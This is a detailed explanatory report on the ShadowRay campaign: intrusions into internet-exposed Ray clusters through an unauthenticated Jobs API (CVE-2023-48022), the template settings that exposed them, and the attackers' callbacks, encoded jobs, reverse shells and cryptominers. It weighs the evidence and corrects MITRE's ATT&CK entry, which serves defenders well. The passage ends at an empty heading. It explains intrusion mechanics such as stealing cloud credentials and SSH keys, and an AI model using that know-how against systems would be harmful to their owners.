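# The 2024 ShadowRay attacks on exposed Ray clusters

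## What happened, and what is Ray?

The ShadowRay campaign was a series of intrusions into clusters, or groups of computers, running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs and artificial intelligence (AI) work over many machines. Oligo Security, the Israeli company that discovered the campaign, dates it from about September 2023 to March 2024. The company made it public on 26 March 2024 in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, after its researchers found outsiders' programs on Ray machines that anyone on the internet could reach. Most of the clusters it identified already carried software that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or let them type commands remotely. The machines also gave access to passwords, cloud accounts and the secret keys that let programs use services such as OpenAI or Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According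 to Oligo Security, AI clusters attracted the attackers because they had graphics processors, which were costly and hard to get in early 2024, and close access to a company's data, models and logins.

The attackers sent their programs through Ray's Jobs API, the interface through which Ray accepts work, which at that time did not check who was sending them. The missing check is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number so that security teams and their scanning tools can identify it consistently. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), an entry for the same flaw in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, is dated 28 November 2023 and lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, denies that the missing check is a flaw, so the CVE record is labelled "disputed".

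Oligo Security named the flaw "ShadowRay" because its record is disputed and many scanning tools ignore disputed records. The name later spread to the attacks, and MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, uses it for both the campaign and the vulnerability. A headline that "ShadowRay affected thousands of servers" could therefore mean that thousands of servers had the flaw or that attackers got into thousands of them. It is clearer to call the attacks the ShadowRay campaign and to refer to the flaw by its CVE number. It also helps to distinguish "exposed" machines, which can be reached from the public internet, from "compromised" ones, where there is evidence that an outsider ran code.

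Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from that one company's report. The MITRE ATT&CK entry cites it for the dates and for all ten techniques listed. The Record's news article *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* is also based on it. Anyscale acknowledged that the researchers had contacted it with what they called evidence of malicious exploitation, and it released a tool for finding open ports, but it did not describe any intrusion it had found itself. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gives a separate count of 315 affected machines on 28 March 2024. Because Censys scans the internet from outside, its count does not show which of those machines attackers had entered.

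Some claims in Oligo Security's report are better supported than others. The researchers saw jobs on compromised clusters and decoded one of the attackers' programs, which is direct evidence that outsiders ran code there. Their totals and their view of who was responsible rely more on inference and are hard to check independently, because the company named no victims. Oligo also sells monitoring of running software, the remedy it recommends. Some press coverage made stronger claims than the report. Oligo wrote that thousands of companies were exposed and hundreds of clusters compromised, while VentureBeat wrote that the flaw had let attackers exploit the workloads and credentials of thousands of companies.

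### What Ray does

Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, as a tool for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Such a program has to simulate situations, train a model on the outcomes and use the model to choose the next action, in a tight loop. Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ray* that these steps vary greatly in how long they take and what hardware they need. Simulating a chess move takes a few milliseconds, while simulating a self-driving car's surroundings can take minutes, and some steps need ordinary processors while others need graphics processors. Researchers had been writing a one-off system for each project, and the Berkeley group wanted one framework that could handle all of these steps.

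To use Ray, a programmer marks a Python function as one that may run on another machine. When the program calls that function, it immediately gets a placeholder for the answer and keeps running. Ray finds a machine with a free processor, runs the function there and fills in the placeholder when the answer is ready. A hundred such calls in a row become a hundred pieces of work, called tasks, that run side by side. Work that has to remember something between calls, such as training a model, runs instead as an actor, a process that keeps its own memory. Moritz and colleagues calculated that 200 machines with 32 processor cores each, working on five-millisecond tasks, would complete 1.28 million tasks a second, and in their experiments Ray scaled past 1.8 million.

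This design suited large language models, which do not fit into the memory of one machine. Cohere, which trains such models, presented its method at Anyscale's 2022 conference. One machine split each batch of training data among the workers, which ran the training step together and returned a measure of the model's error. Anyscale noted that a single line of code could express the whole operation. At the same conference, Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, discussed how OpenAI had used Ray to train its largest model. BigDATAwire later reported that the models behind ChatGPT were among those trained with Ray.

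By early 2024, Ray was in common use at large technology companies. Anyscale listed Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, and VentureBeat added Instacart, Shopify and LinkedIn. Nobody has identified any of these companies as a victim of the campaign. Bishop Fox (2023), a security firm that had reported the missing check to Anyscale, put downloads of Ray's Docker image (a package containing the software and everything it needs to run) at about five million. That figure is a better measure of popularity than of the number of installations, since one company's automated systems may download the same image repeatedly.

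### Clusters, the dashboard and the Jobs API

Ray runs on a cluster, a group of machines, called nodes, that work as one. According to the *Key Concepts* page of Ray's documentation, a cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node can do the same work as the others, but it also runs the processes that manage the cluster, including the autoscaler. The autoscaler adds nodes when running programs request more processors than the cluster has, and removes nodes that sit idle. On a commercial cloud, it can therefore rent more machines without a person approving each one.

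The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page for watching and managing the cluster. By default the dashboard uses port 8265; a port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program on a computer. The dashboard lists active, finished and failed jobs, shows how much processor power, memory and network capacity each machine is using, and lets engineers search the logs. An engineer whose training run has stalled might use it to find the faulty machine. AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud, warns that anyone with access to the dashboard can also submit jobs, kill running actors and change the state of the cluster.

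The Jobs API shares the dashboard's port. An API is an interface for other programs, and with this one a developer can write an application on a laptop and run it on a remote cluster. Ray's developers recommend the Jobs API as the normal way to run work.

### The life of an ordinary job

Ray's quickstart guide gives a minimal example of a job. A developer writes a Python script with one function, which returns the words "hello world", and saves it in an empty folder. The developer then gives Ray's submission tool the cluster's address, the folder, and the command that starts the script. The tool sends the job to the cluster over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The job consists of the command, called the "entrypoint", and a description of the files, software packages and settings that the command needs.

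Ray assigns the job an identifier, copies the folder to all the nodes, and installs any packages the developer has listed. It then starts the command, by default on the head node. The resulting process, known as the driver, calls the function. Ray chooses a node to run the function on and returns the result to the driver, which prints it. The two words appear on the developer's screen, followed by a message that the job succeeded.

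A job that trains a model for a week goes through the same steps. The developer can disconnect while it runs, because the job continues until it finishes or fails, someone stops it, or the cluster shuts down. The developer can return later to check the job's status, read its output or cancel it.

Ray does not check what the command is for at any point in this sequence. The command doesn't have to be Python, since jobs can also consist of shell commands, the typed instructions administrators use to control a Linux machine. Ray's developers acknowledge in *Security*, the documentation page on safe use, that Ray "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's control of a machine, and S3 is Amazon's storage service.) Ray is designed to run the code it receives, so it runs a cryptominer submitted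 through the Jobs API like any other job.

### Why a cluster holds secrets and expensive processors

A training program depends on many other services. It reads data from storage and saves copies of the partly trained model during training. It may also download other models from Hugging Face or report its progress to a monitoring service. Each service requires proof of permission, and because nobody is there to type a password, the proof must be stored where the program can read it. Often it is a token, a secret string that lets a program use an account without a password. Anyone who copies the token can generally use the account too, until the token expires or the owner cancels it.

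Tokens are commonly stored in environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts. According to Ray's *Environment Dependencies*, variables already set on a cluster are visible to all of Ray's workers, so developers don't have to supply them with each job. A more recent guide, NVIDIA's *Environment Variable Precedence in NeMo RL*, uses a Hugging Face token as its example of a value that every worker inherits. When a job fetches its files from Amazon's storage, Ray relies on an Amazon software library to find a login in the environment variables or in a credentials file on the machine.

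Ray can run several jobs on one cluster, but its developers state that it does not try to isolate them from one another, and that it has no access controls for the developers who share the cluster. They advise running separate clusters for work that must stay isolated. On a shared cluster, a new job starts with whatever variables and storage access the owner has set up for everyone.

A Ray job can also reach beyond its cluster through a cloud role, a set of permissions attached to a rented machine. A program on that machine can usually obtain temporary credentials for the role without a password. In the standard setup for Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes had full permissions over both EC2, which rents out machines, and S3, which stores files. Ray's autoscaler needs some of these permissions to start machines. The developers called the setting a good default for trying Ray out and suggested that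 owners might want to reduce it. With the default unchanged, a program on one node could start or delete other machines in the company's account and read or erase the company's stored files. In late 2023, Bishop Fox's testers used a separate flaw, which Anyscale then fixed, to extract such credentials from a Ray cluster and take control of another machine in the same account.

Attackers can profit more directly from the processors by using them to mine cryptocurrency. Graphics processors carry out many small calculations at once, which both neural networks and the mining of some cryptocurrencies require. An attacker who runs a cryptominer, a program that earns cryptocurrency by using a machine's processors, on a hijacked machine keeps the coins while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Oligo Security reported that most nodes in the compromised clusters had graphics processors.

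Mining needs little attention once it is running. A reverse shell is more useful to an attacker who wants to search a machine for passwords and tokens, because it lets the attacker type commands on that machine. In a reverse shell, the compromised machine opens the connection to the attacker, since firewalls often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

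## Why could strangers run code on these clusters?

An outsider could run a program on someone else's Ray cluster only if the Jobs API accepted work without a login and its port was reachable from the internet. By default, Ray didn't require a login. Whether the port was reachable depended on how each owner had set up the cluster and the network around it, so many Ray users were never at risk from the internet.

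### An interface without a login

Bishop Fox's researchers found that the check was missing on 22 August 2023 and told Anyscale six days later. They published their advisory on 27 November, after giving Anyscale 90 days to prepare a response. They had tested Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0.

In the main demonstration, the researchers wrote a job with a command to print the Linux file that lists user accounts. Testers often choose that file because reading it is harmless and proves that a command ran. They sent the job to the dashboard's port as an ordinary web request, and Ray replied with a job ID. A second request, for the job's log, returned the list of accounts. Neither request contained a password, token or other proof of identity.

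The researchers got the same result with Ray's own Python toolkit for submitting jobs and with Ray Client, which uses port 10001 and lets users work interactively with a remote cluster. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported a variation on a third port. Owners could turn on mutual TLS, which makes both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. Even then, according to Bishop Fox, an owner could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting that colleague submit jobs.

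The demonstration proved that the check was missing, but the advisory included no estimate of how many clusters strangers could reach. The technique was easy to repeat. When Protect AI, which runs a bug-bounty platform for AI software, disclosed related flaws on 16 November, it also published a module that submitted jobs in the same way. The module was for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks.

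The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), can mislead on two points. It names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which Bishop Fox tested, but later versions lacked the check too. It also classifies the problem as server-side request forgery, which is a different flaw, probably because Bishop Fox's first advisory swapped the CVE numbers of the two flaws. The company corrected them on 4 December. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework* repeated the swap and later corrected it, so other early coverage may have the wrong number.

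### From one job to the whole cluster

A job can call functions that Ray runs on other nodes, so an outsider's program can spread through a cluster as a training run does, without the outsider having to break into each machine.

Bishop Fox also found a way to log in to the machines directly. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, the head node kept a private key for SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. Ray used this key to log in to the other nodes. The researchers used a flaw in the dashboard's log viewer to read the cluster's startup settings, which gave the key's location, and then to read the key itself. The advisory shows a login to the machine that served the dashboard, under an account with administrator rights. The settings file and the key were both in the home directory of Ray's own user account, so a job running under that account could presumably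 read them without the flaw.

The cloud role gave access beyond the cluster. Bishop Fox's researchers made the dashboard request the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that Amazon's cloud provides for this purpose. They used these credentials, which were valid for about six hours, to change the startup instructions of another machine in the same account. When they started that machine, it opened a reverse shell to them with full administrator rights.

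A job runs on the machine itself, so it can query the metadata service without going through the dashboard. Bishop Fox wrote that an attacker could "attempt" to get the credentials this way, but demonstrated only the route through the dashboard. An owner could limit the damage by replacing the broad default permissions with a narrower role in the cluster's configuration file, as Ray's guide for Amazon's cloud explained.

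### Why version 2.8.1 did not close the route

Researchers disclosed four other flaws in Ray at about the same time. None of them required a login:

- CVE-2023-6019 let an outsider run operating-system commands by adding them to a request for a processor profile, a measurement of what a program spends its time on. OSV's *CVE-2023-6019* (2023) gives it a severity score of 9.8, the same as the missing check.
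- CVE-2023-6020, as described in NVD's *CVE-2023-6020*, let an outsider read any file on the server through a directory meant for the fixed parts of a web page.
- CVE-2023-6021 is the log-viewer flaw that exposed the SSH key. NVD's *CVE-2023-6021* also describes it as giving access to any file.
- CVE-2023-48023 is the server-side request forgery that Bishop Fox used to get the cloud credentials. It let an outsider make the dashboard fetch a web address and pass back the answer.

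Anyscale fixed all four by version 2.8.1, released on 1 December 2023. But the Jobs API still gave outsiders the same abilities, since a job can run commands, read files and send requests to other machines. Upgraded clusters therefore still ran jobs for anyone who could reach the port.

### How a private port became public

A computer usually has several network interfaces. The loopback interface carries traffic only between programs on the same machine, while the others connect the machine to networks. A program that opens a port "binds" it to one interface or to all of them, using the address 0.0.0.0 to mean all. Other machines cannot connect directly to a dashboard bound to loopback, but they can connect to one bound to all interfaces from any network the machine is on, unless a firewall blocks the traffic.

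Oligo Security wrote that many of the ready-made setup files companies copy from GitHub left Ray vulnerable. The reason it gave was that the dashboard "always" binds to all interfaces which, together with port forwarding, could expose the machine to the internet by default. Ray's documentation from spring 2024 does not support "always". The setting depended on how the owner installed Ray:

| How the owner started Ray | Where the dashboard listened | What else had to be open |
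|---|---|---|
| By hand, with Ray's start command | Loopback only, unless the owner changed the setting | The firewall |
| In a Docker container | The owner had to choose; Ray's example used all interfaces | The container's port and the firewall |
| On Amazon's cloud, from the full example file | All interfaces | The firewall |
| On Microsoft's Azure cloud, from the full example file | Loopback only, because the file left the setting out | The firewall, after a change of setting |
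| On Kubernetes, following Ray's guide | All interfaces | An external gateway or a forwarded port |

Ray's *Cluster Management CLI* gives the default for the start command, and Ray's *Cluster YAML Configuration Options* gives the two cloud examples. These copies date from the end of the campaign, and earlier versions may have differed.

The safer setting inconvenienced developers. In *Cannot connect to cluster other than using loopback address on head node*, a thread on Ray's user forum, someone who had launched a cluster from the Amazon template could not submit jobs from a laptop because the dashboard listened only on loopback. The person who replied apologised that the example "should have better defaults" and suggested setting the dashboard's address explicitly. By spring 2024, the full Amazon example bound the dashboard to all interfaces, under a comment that users did not need to change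 the start command. In *Accessing Ray Dashboard from another machine*, a developer on Google's cloud wanted to open the dashboard in a browser at home. One person recommended binding to all interfaces and added that some authentication might be needed.

A firewall could still keep strangers out of a cluster that was bound to all interfaces. On Amazon's cloud, a set of firewall rules called a security group controls which traffic reaches a machine. According to AWS's *Authorize inbound traffic for your Linux instances*, new groups block access from the internet until the owner adds a rule. In the forum thread *Preferred way to connect to the 10001 port?*, a user reported that a cluster launched with Ray's autoscaler did not open the Ray Client port, so they had to open it by hand or use an SSH tunnel, which carries the traffic inside an authenticated login. The dashboard's port probably started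 out closed too. An owner who opened it to every address, instead of only the office network, would have removed the last barrier to strangers.

Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, also had a barrier to outside access. Ray's configuration guide advised binding the dashboard to all interfaces "for most use-cases" so that programs outside the Ray cluster could use it. But the guide's example gave the head node an address that worked only inside the Kubernetes cluster. To make the head node public, an owner had to choose a different type of service or set up an ingress, a gateway that lets in web traffic from outside.

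Port forwarding, which relays traffic from a port on the user's own machine into the cluster, could get around that barrier. Ray's Kubernetes quickstart recommended it as a simple way to experiment, with a command that accepted connections on all interfaces of the user's machine. This would usually be harmless on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented machine with a public address and an open firewall, anyone on the internet could use the relay. Ray's dashboard guide contained the same command and suggested opening the dashboard at the address of a virtual machine. The guide also warned, under the heading "Danger", against exposing the dashboard publicly without authentication, and a note advised against using port forwarding in production. In a version of the quickstart from about late 2025, the command no longer accepted connections on all interfaces.

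Oligo Security was therefore wrong about "always" but right that copied templates could make exposure more likely. With the full Amazon example, one careless firewall rule was enough to expose a cluster, while a cluster started by hand needed a second change. Oligo did not trace how any victim's port was opened, so we don't know how many owners followed a template and how many opened the port deliberately.

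### Is a missing login a flaw?

Anyscale replied to the disclosures on 30 November 2023. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that owners install Ray to run programs sent over a network, so anyone allowed to send requests to the dashboard can already run any code on their machines. A bug that gives that person another way to run code therefore adds nothing to what they can do. For this reason, Anyscale classified the four problems it had fixed as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and it did not consider the missing login a bug at all.

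On this view, the security boundary between people the owner trusts and everyone else has to lie outside the cluster, and the owner enforces it with private networks and firewalls. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared that users would rely on "the facade of security" and neglect the network. Someone who saw a login page might decide that the port was safe to open.

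This worry has some basis in Ray's design. A password on the Jobs API alone would have left other ways in, because Ray Client and the third port also let people run code. Ray's developers point out that its components exchange Python objects in a format that can run code when a program unpacks it. They had already warned on their security page that anyone who could reach the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client could run arbitrary code, and had said that whoever provided the machines was responsible for the network. Bishop Fox considered the missing check a critical vulnerability but recommended much the same protection as Anyscale: an isolated network or, if people needed the dashboard from outside, a proxy that required a login.

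Many users may not have known what they were exposing. Oligo Security found that industry experts it spoke to were unaware of the Jobs API in the dashboard and had not heard of the CVE. The company did not say how many people it asked or how it chose them, so this evidence is anecdotal. The claim is still plausible, because a page for watching jobs and reading logs does not look like a way to take over a machine. Many scanning tools would also not have alerted users, because the CVE record was labeled "disputed".

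Other users understood the danger. In the forum thread *Securing the Ray clusters*, one described Ray as "essentially wide open" to anyone who had found the cluster and asked whether built-in security was planned. The answer was that there were no current plans and that securing a cluster was "up to users". The questioner worried that anyone who knew where the cluster was could run code with its cloud account's permissions, and said some corporate customers would refuse to adopt Ray without a login. Bearchell had reported the same problem through Protect AI's platform, where both reports were closed because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

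Securing the network outside the cluster also took expertise. On 22 March 2024, four days before Oligo Security published its findings, Bernsen and Thomas (2024) explained how to do it on Google's cloud in *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine*. They accepted that the protection had to come from outside Ray, and their recommendations included rules on which traffic may reach Ray, a service that checks users' identities before letting them through, machines without public addresses, and separate accounts with minimal permissions for each cluster. A company with a security team could set all this up, but a researcher who had copied a template to start an experiment might not know that any of it was necessary.

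Anyscale's fear of false confidence applies best to owners who would open the port only because they saw a login page. The owners of the exposed clusters had already left it open without a login. If Ray had required a token by default, a stranger would have had to steal or guess one to submit a job through the open port. An optional login would have helped much less, because owners who missed the warnings would probably have missed the option too.

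Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection, but gave no date. During the campaign, cluster owners who wanted a login still had to add one themselves by putting a proxy or some other tool in front of Ray. Ray did not get token authentication until version 2.52.0.

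## How did the attackers find exposed clusters, and what did they do there?

Oligo Security published evidence from many intrusions but no full account of any one. The evidence consists of jobs in the clusters' histories, open reverse shells, running cryptominers, and two payloads (programs that an attacker wants a machine to run) that Oligo's researchers read. It suggests that an attacker first checked whether a machine would run code, then took control of it or installed a miner. This order is plausible, but few of the traces have dates. Oligo also wrote that most of the clusters it identified had miners or reverse shells, but did not say how many had both, so some victims may have had only a miner.

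### Finding machines by callback

One job on a compromised cluster contained encoded text. Oligo Security's researchers decoded it and found Python code that made the machine look up a domain name. The domain belonged to a free public server for Interactsh, an open-source tool for security testing.

Such a lookup uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A machine usually sends its query to a resolver, a server run by its cloud or internet provider. The resolver passes the query to the server responsible for that name, here the Interactsh server. That server records the query as soon as it arrives, so the name doesn't need to have an address.

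According to *Interactsh Overview*, a guide from the tool's developer, ProjectDiscovery, Interactsh has two parts. A client on the tester's computer generates addresses and later collects records of any contact with them, while a server on the public internet waits for that contact. The contact is called an out-of-band callback because the result reaches the tester through a third machine rather than in the reply to the original request.

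Testers use callbacks to find flaws that produce no visible result. For example, a tester may suspect that a website runs commands typed into a form, even though the page looks the same whatever they type. The tester can enter a command that contacts a newly generated Interactsh address. If the Interactsh server records a contact, the command almost certainly ran, since nobody else knew the address.

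On a Ray cluster, the attacker submitted the job, Ray ran it, the machine looked up the name, and the Interactsh server notified the attacker. Oligo wrote that the notification gave the attacker the compromised machine's IP address. With DNS, however, the server normally sees the address of the resolver that forwarded the lookup. An attacker can still identify the machine by putting a different name in each target's job and recording which target got which name. The code can also add information to the name before looking it up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded an attack on other software in which the code added the name of the account it was running under. Code could add the machine's IP address in the same way. Oligo did not specify which method the attackers used on Ray.

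An attacker who doesn't know which of many targets will work can send nearly the same job to all of them and wait for callbacks. Machines that are switched off, protected by a firewall or running something other than Ray never call back, so the Interactsh records list the machines that ran the code. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes this use of callbacks in a later wave of attacks on Ray, which it attributes to different attackers. These later attackers sent jobs across the internet that requested a web page under the same public Interactsh domain. A web request usually shows the server the public address of the machine or its network's gateway, so it identifies the victim more directly than a DNS lookup.

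An attacker could have confirmed each success without a callback, because the Jobs API returns a job ID and lets the sender read the job's log, as Bishop Fox had demonstrated. But reading the log takes at least one more request to each machine and a program written specifically for Ray. A callback works the same way with any software, so someone who already scans for dozens of other flaws can add Ray to the list and collect all the results in one place.

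Many people scan this way. ProjectDiscovery released Interactsh on 16 April 2021, and Unit 42 saw the first attempts to abuse it two days later. By early September, Unit 42 had recorded about 32,200 Interactsh hits in its web-filtering data. GreyNoise (2026), a company that records internet scanning with its own sensors, counted 3,979 web sessions containing callback addresses in a single week of early 2026. They came from 245 IP addresses and formed 82 scanning campaigns. Both counts cover all kinds of software, and neither dates from the months of the ShadowRay campaign.

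One callback job is weak evidence of who sent it, because callbacks are common. Unit 42 noted that both researchers and attackers use Interactsh, and a researcher counting vulnerable clusters could submit a job that only looked up a domain name. Oligo attributed the job to the attackers and found it on a cluster that it considered compromised, but it did not report what else was on that cluster or when the job ran. We therefore can't tell whether the sender came back to install a miner or somebody else did.

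Oligo also concluded that the attackers used the free servers to avoid detection. A shared server does help hide its users, since they don't have to register a domain that investigators could trace to them. But its domain name is well known, so anyone who monitors DNS traffic can look for it. In 2021, Palo Alto Networks' DNS filter already classified Interactsh's domain at the time as malicious. The attackers may have chosen the public servers simply because they were free and ready to use.

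### Where the target addresses came from

Nobody has published evidence of how the attackers found clusters to send their jobs to in 2023 and 2024. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the organisation behind ATT&CK, has an entry on the campaign that starts with a scan of public IP addresses, but it states only that adversaries "can" scan for machines that might host Ray dashboards. By contrast, MITRE wrote that the researchers had found evidence of reverse shells and miners. A scan is a reasonable assumption about how such an attack begins, but nobody reported observing one.

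The attackers may have scanned the internet for open ports themselves and then sent jobs only to machines that responded like Ray. They may also have taken the addresses from a company such as Censys or Shodan, which scan the whole internet and let people search the results. Both could list Ray machines soon after Oligo's disclosure, but this doesn't prove that a usable list existed when the campaign began. The Shodan chart that Lumelsky and Elbaz published starts in April 2024.

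The attackers may also have skipped searching and sent a job to port 8265 on every address in a large range, using callbacks to identify the ones that worked. Logs from autumn 2023 might distinguish these possibilities, but Oligo published no such logs. Sending jobs everywhere would have left failed requests at many addresses that had never hosted Ray, far more than if the attackers had worked from an accurate list and contacted mostly real clusters.

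### Encoded jobs

The attackers had encoded the callback code in base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters. It rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a fixed table, so "ray" becomes "cmF5". Anyone can reverse the process, because the table is public and built into most programming languages. Unlike encryption, base64 has no secret key, so Oligo's researchers could read the attackers' code without one.

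Encoding still hides the Interactsh server's name from an engineer or security tool that does a simple search of the job history for it. But when the job runs, the machine has to decode the name before looking it up, so a company that recorded its DNS traffic would have had the name in plain text. The encoded job might also have stood out to an engineer who opened the job list, since ordinary training jobs usually start with a readable command.

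Oligo interpreted the Base64 encoding as an attempt to evade detection, but the attackers may also have used it to keep their code intact. A job's command travels inside a web request and then passes through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Each handles quotation marks and line breaks differently, so a Python program of several lines can easily arrive damaged. Base64 avoids this because it contains no quotation marks and usually no line breaks. The code alone doesn't reveal why the attackers used it.

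Oligo wrote that this code ran successfully on "the Ray clusters", in the plural, but did not give a number.

### Reverse shells

A callback proves only that a machine will run code, so the attackers opened reverse shells to explore the machines more conveniently.

The evidence for this stage is stronger than for the callback. Oligo found several reverse shells, some still active when its researchers looked, and published images of attackers opening them successfully. SOCRadar's *ShadowRay Campaign Exploits Critical Ray Framework Vulnerabilities to Compromise AI Workloads Globally* (2024), a retelling by another security company, includes captions that appear to come from Oligo's screenshots. One describes a Ray job history that shows attackers stealing passwords and launching a reverse shell. This is one of the few published traces that seem to place two kinds of activity on the same cluster.

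MITRE ATT&CK adds that the attackers used Python's pty module, which creates a pseudo-terminal so that a program behaves as though a person were at a keyboard. Without one, a reverse shell can run simple commands but has trouble with programs that ask for a password or redraw the screen. Oligo's text does not mention the module, so ATT&CK's contributors probably saw it in a screenshot.

Many of the machines kept a history of earlier commands. Oligo pointed out that this history could show an intruder what a machine was for and might contain secrets that engineers had typed. Oligo did not publish a record of what the attackers typed in their shells.

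Oligo described the reverse shells as a way of "gaining persistency", meaning lasting access. A reverse shell ends when its connection drops or its program stops, so it doesn't survive a restart unless something on the machine starts it again. An attacker who lost a shell on an exposed cluster could submit another job through the same open port.

The later attackers prepared for restarts more thoroughly. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found scheduled tasks that downloaded and ran the attackers' script every 15 minutes, and services named to look like parts of the operating system. Those attackers also added their own SSH keys, which would let them log in directly. Oligo's 2024 report describes none of these measures. The earlier attackers may not have needed them, or Oligo may not have found them.

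### The attempt to gain higher privileges

A program on a Linux machine normally has the permissions of the account that started it. The administrator account, called root, can read and change almost everything, so intruders who get into an ordinary account often try to gain root access.

Oligo's researchers examined a reverse-shell payload that the attackers had placed behind a shortened web link. The payload tried to raise the attackers' privileges with sudo, a Linux command that lets approved users run other commands as root. This could not have worked on that machine because sudo was not installed. Containers, the self-contained packages in which many companies run Ray, often lack sudo because their makers leave out tools that the main program doesn't need.

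The payload relied on an open-source script, and SOCRadar reported that none of the 59 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it. A harmful file can still pass these scans, because antivirus software has trouble classifying short scripts made of commands that system administrators also use for legitimate work.

Many attackers would not have needed sudo. Oligo reported that many of the clusters already ran as root, so a job submitted to one of them had root's permissions. The job histories support this, because they include several successful attempts to read the Linux file that stores password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). An ordinary account can't normally open that file, so those jobs almost certainly ran as root or with similar permissions.

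Root access inside a container gives an attacker control over the container's files and programs, but the host machine may still block access to everything else. An attacker's reach beyond the container depended on what the owner had connected to it. In one case, according to a caption in SOCRadar's article, the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes was running with administrator permissions over the Kubernetes API. An attacker who could use those permissions might have controlled other applications on the same system without breaking out of a container, though neither Oligo nor SOCRadar reported that anyone did.

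### Miners on disk and in memory

Oligo found three kinds of cryptominer on the clusters: XMRig, NBMiner and a Java-based miner for a cryptocurrency called Zephyr. It published images of the miners and, in at least one case, the command that started the miner.

Most miners join a pool, a group that shares the calculations and divides the coins. The mining program needs the address of the pool's server and the account to credit. The attackers supplied both in that command, so anyone who could see the list of running programs could read them. Oligo used one such command to find an attacker's account on a pool's public leaderboard, which is also the source for later estimates of what the attackers earned.

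The attackers loaded some copies of the XMRig miner straight into memory without saving them to disk, which left no file for antivirus software to scan or an investigator to recover. These copies would have disappeared when the machine restarted, and someone who examined only the disk afterwards could have missed them. While running, though, they still appeared as processes, used the processors heavily and kept connections to their mining pools.

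Oligo emphasised that the attackers used the clusters' graphics processors for mining. NBMiner is consistent with this, since it is made for graphics processors. XMRig is best known for mining Monero, whose calculations favour ordinary processors, and Zephyr uses the same kind of calculation. Finding XMRig on a cluster therefore doesn't show that anyone was using its graphics processors. Machines with strong graphics processors usually have many ordinary processor cores too, so the attackers could profit from both.

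It is also unclear how the miners spread within a cluster. Oligo reported that the attackers mined on the nodes but did not explain how the miners got there. The head node, where a job's command normally starts, may not have the most valuable hardware. The attackers could have used Ray to send the miner to the worker nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz documented this technique in the 2025 attacks, where a program used Ray to list all the working nodes and ran the attackers' script on each.

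### The campaign in MITRE ATT&CK

Security teams use ATT&CK to compare attacks and to decide which signs to look for in their own systems. MITRE created its entry for the campaign, number C0045, on 2 December 2024, with contributions from three people at the electronics company NEC. The entry has the following ten techniques, most of which match Oligo's text:

| ATT&CK technique | How the entry applies it | Oligo's account |
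|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Attackers used CVE-2023-48022 on exposed Ray servers | Agrees |
| Python (T1059.006) | The pty module opened reverse shells | Reports reverse shells; text doesn't name the module |
| Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) | Attackers ran commands in interactive and reverse shells | Reports shells, but no changes to their configuration |
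| Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Attackers downloaded a payload to gain root access | The payload tried sudo, which the machine lacked |
| Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | Attackers downloaded and ran XMRig | Agrees; some copies ran only in memory |
| Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013) | Python code was "Base64-encrypted" | Encoded, not encrypted |
| Obtain Capabilities: Tool (T1588.002) | Attackers used XMRig and Interactsh | Agrees |
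| /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | Attackers read the password-hash file | Agrees; job history shows it |
| Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Attackers mined on graphics processors | Agrees, without details for each miner |
| System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | DNS queries identified the machines' IP addresses | Agrees, but doesn't explain how |

The mistake about encryption is minor, because the technique covers both encoded and encrypted files. MITRE's data file for the campaign repeats it.

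The entry on privilege escalation is more misleading. A reader could easily take "to gain root access" to mean that the attackers succeeded, but Oligo described one attempt, on a machine where it could not have worked. The category is also a poor fit because it covers attackers who exploit a software flaw to get higher permissions. Sudo is a normal administrative tool, and ATT&CK has a separate technique for its abuse.

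The entry on shell configuration has the least support. It refers to keeping access by editing the files that a shell reads when it starts, so that the attacker's commands run whenever someone opens a new session. Running commands in a reverse shell doesn't require this. Lumelsky and Elbaz found edits to a shell's startup file in the 2025 attacks, but Oligo's text on the original campaign mentions none. A security team that relied on the ATT&CK entry to investigate an intrusion from 2023 or 2024 might find those files unchanged and wrongly conclude that the cluster was clean. Ray's job history, the running processes and the outgoing connections would be better places to start, because Oligo found its evidence there.

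## How many clusters were compromised, and whose were they?

Oligo Security's evidence points to hundreds of compromised clusters. Other published figures run to thousands of servers or companies. The figures differ mostly because some sources counted machines and others counted clusters, internet addresses or owners, and several mixed exposed systems with compromised ones. Nobody outside Oligo appears to have published a count of compromised clusters.

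### The published figures

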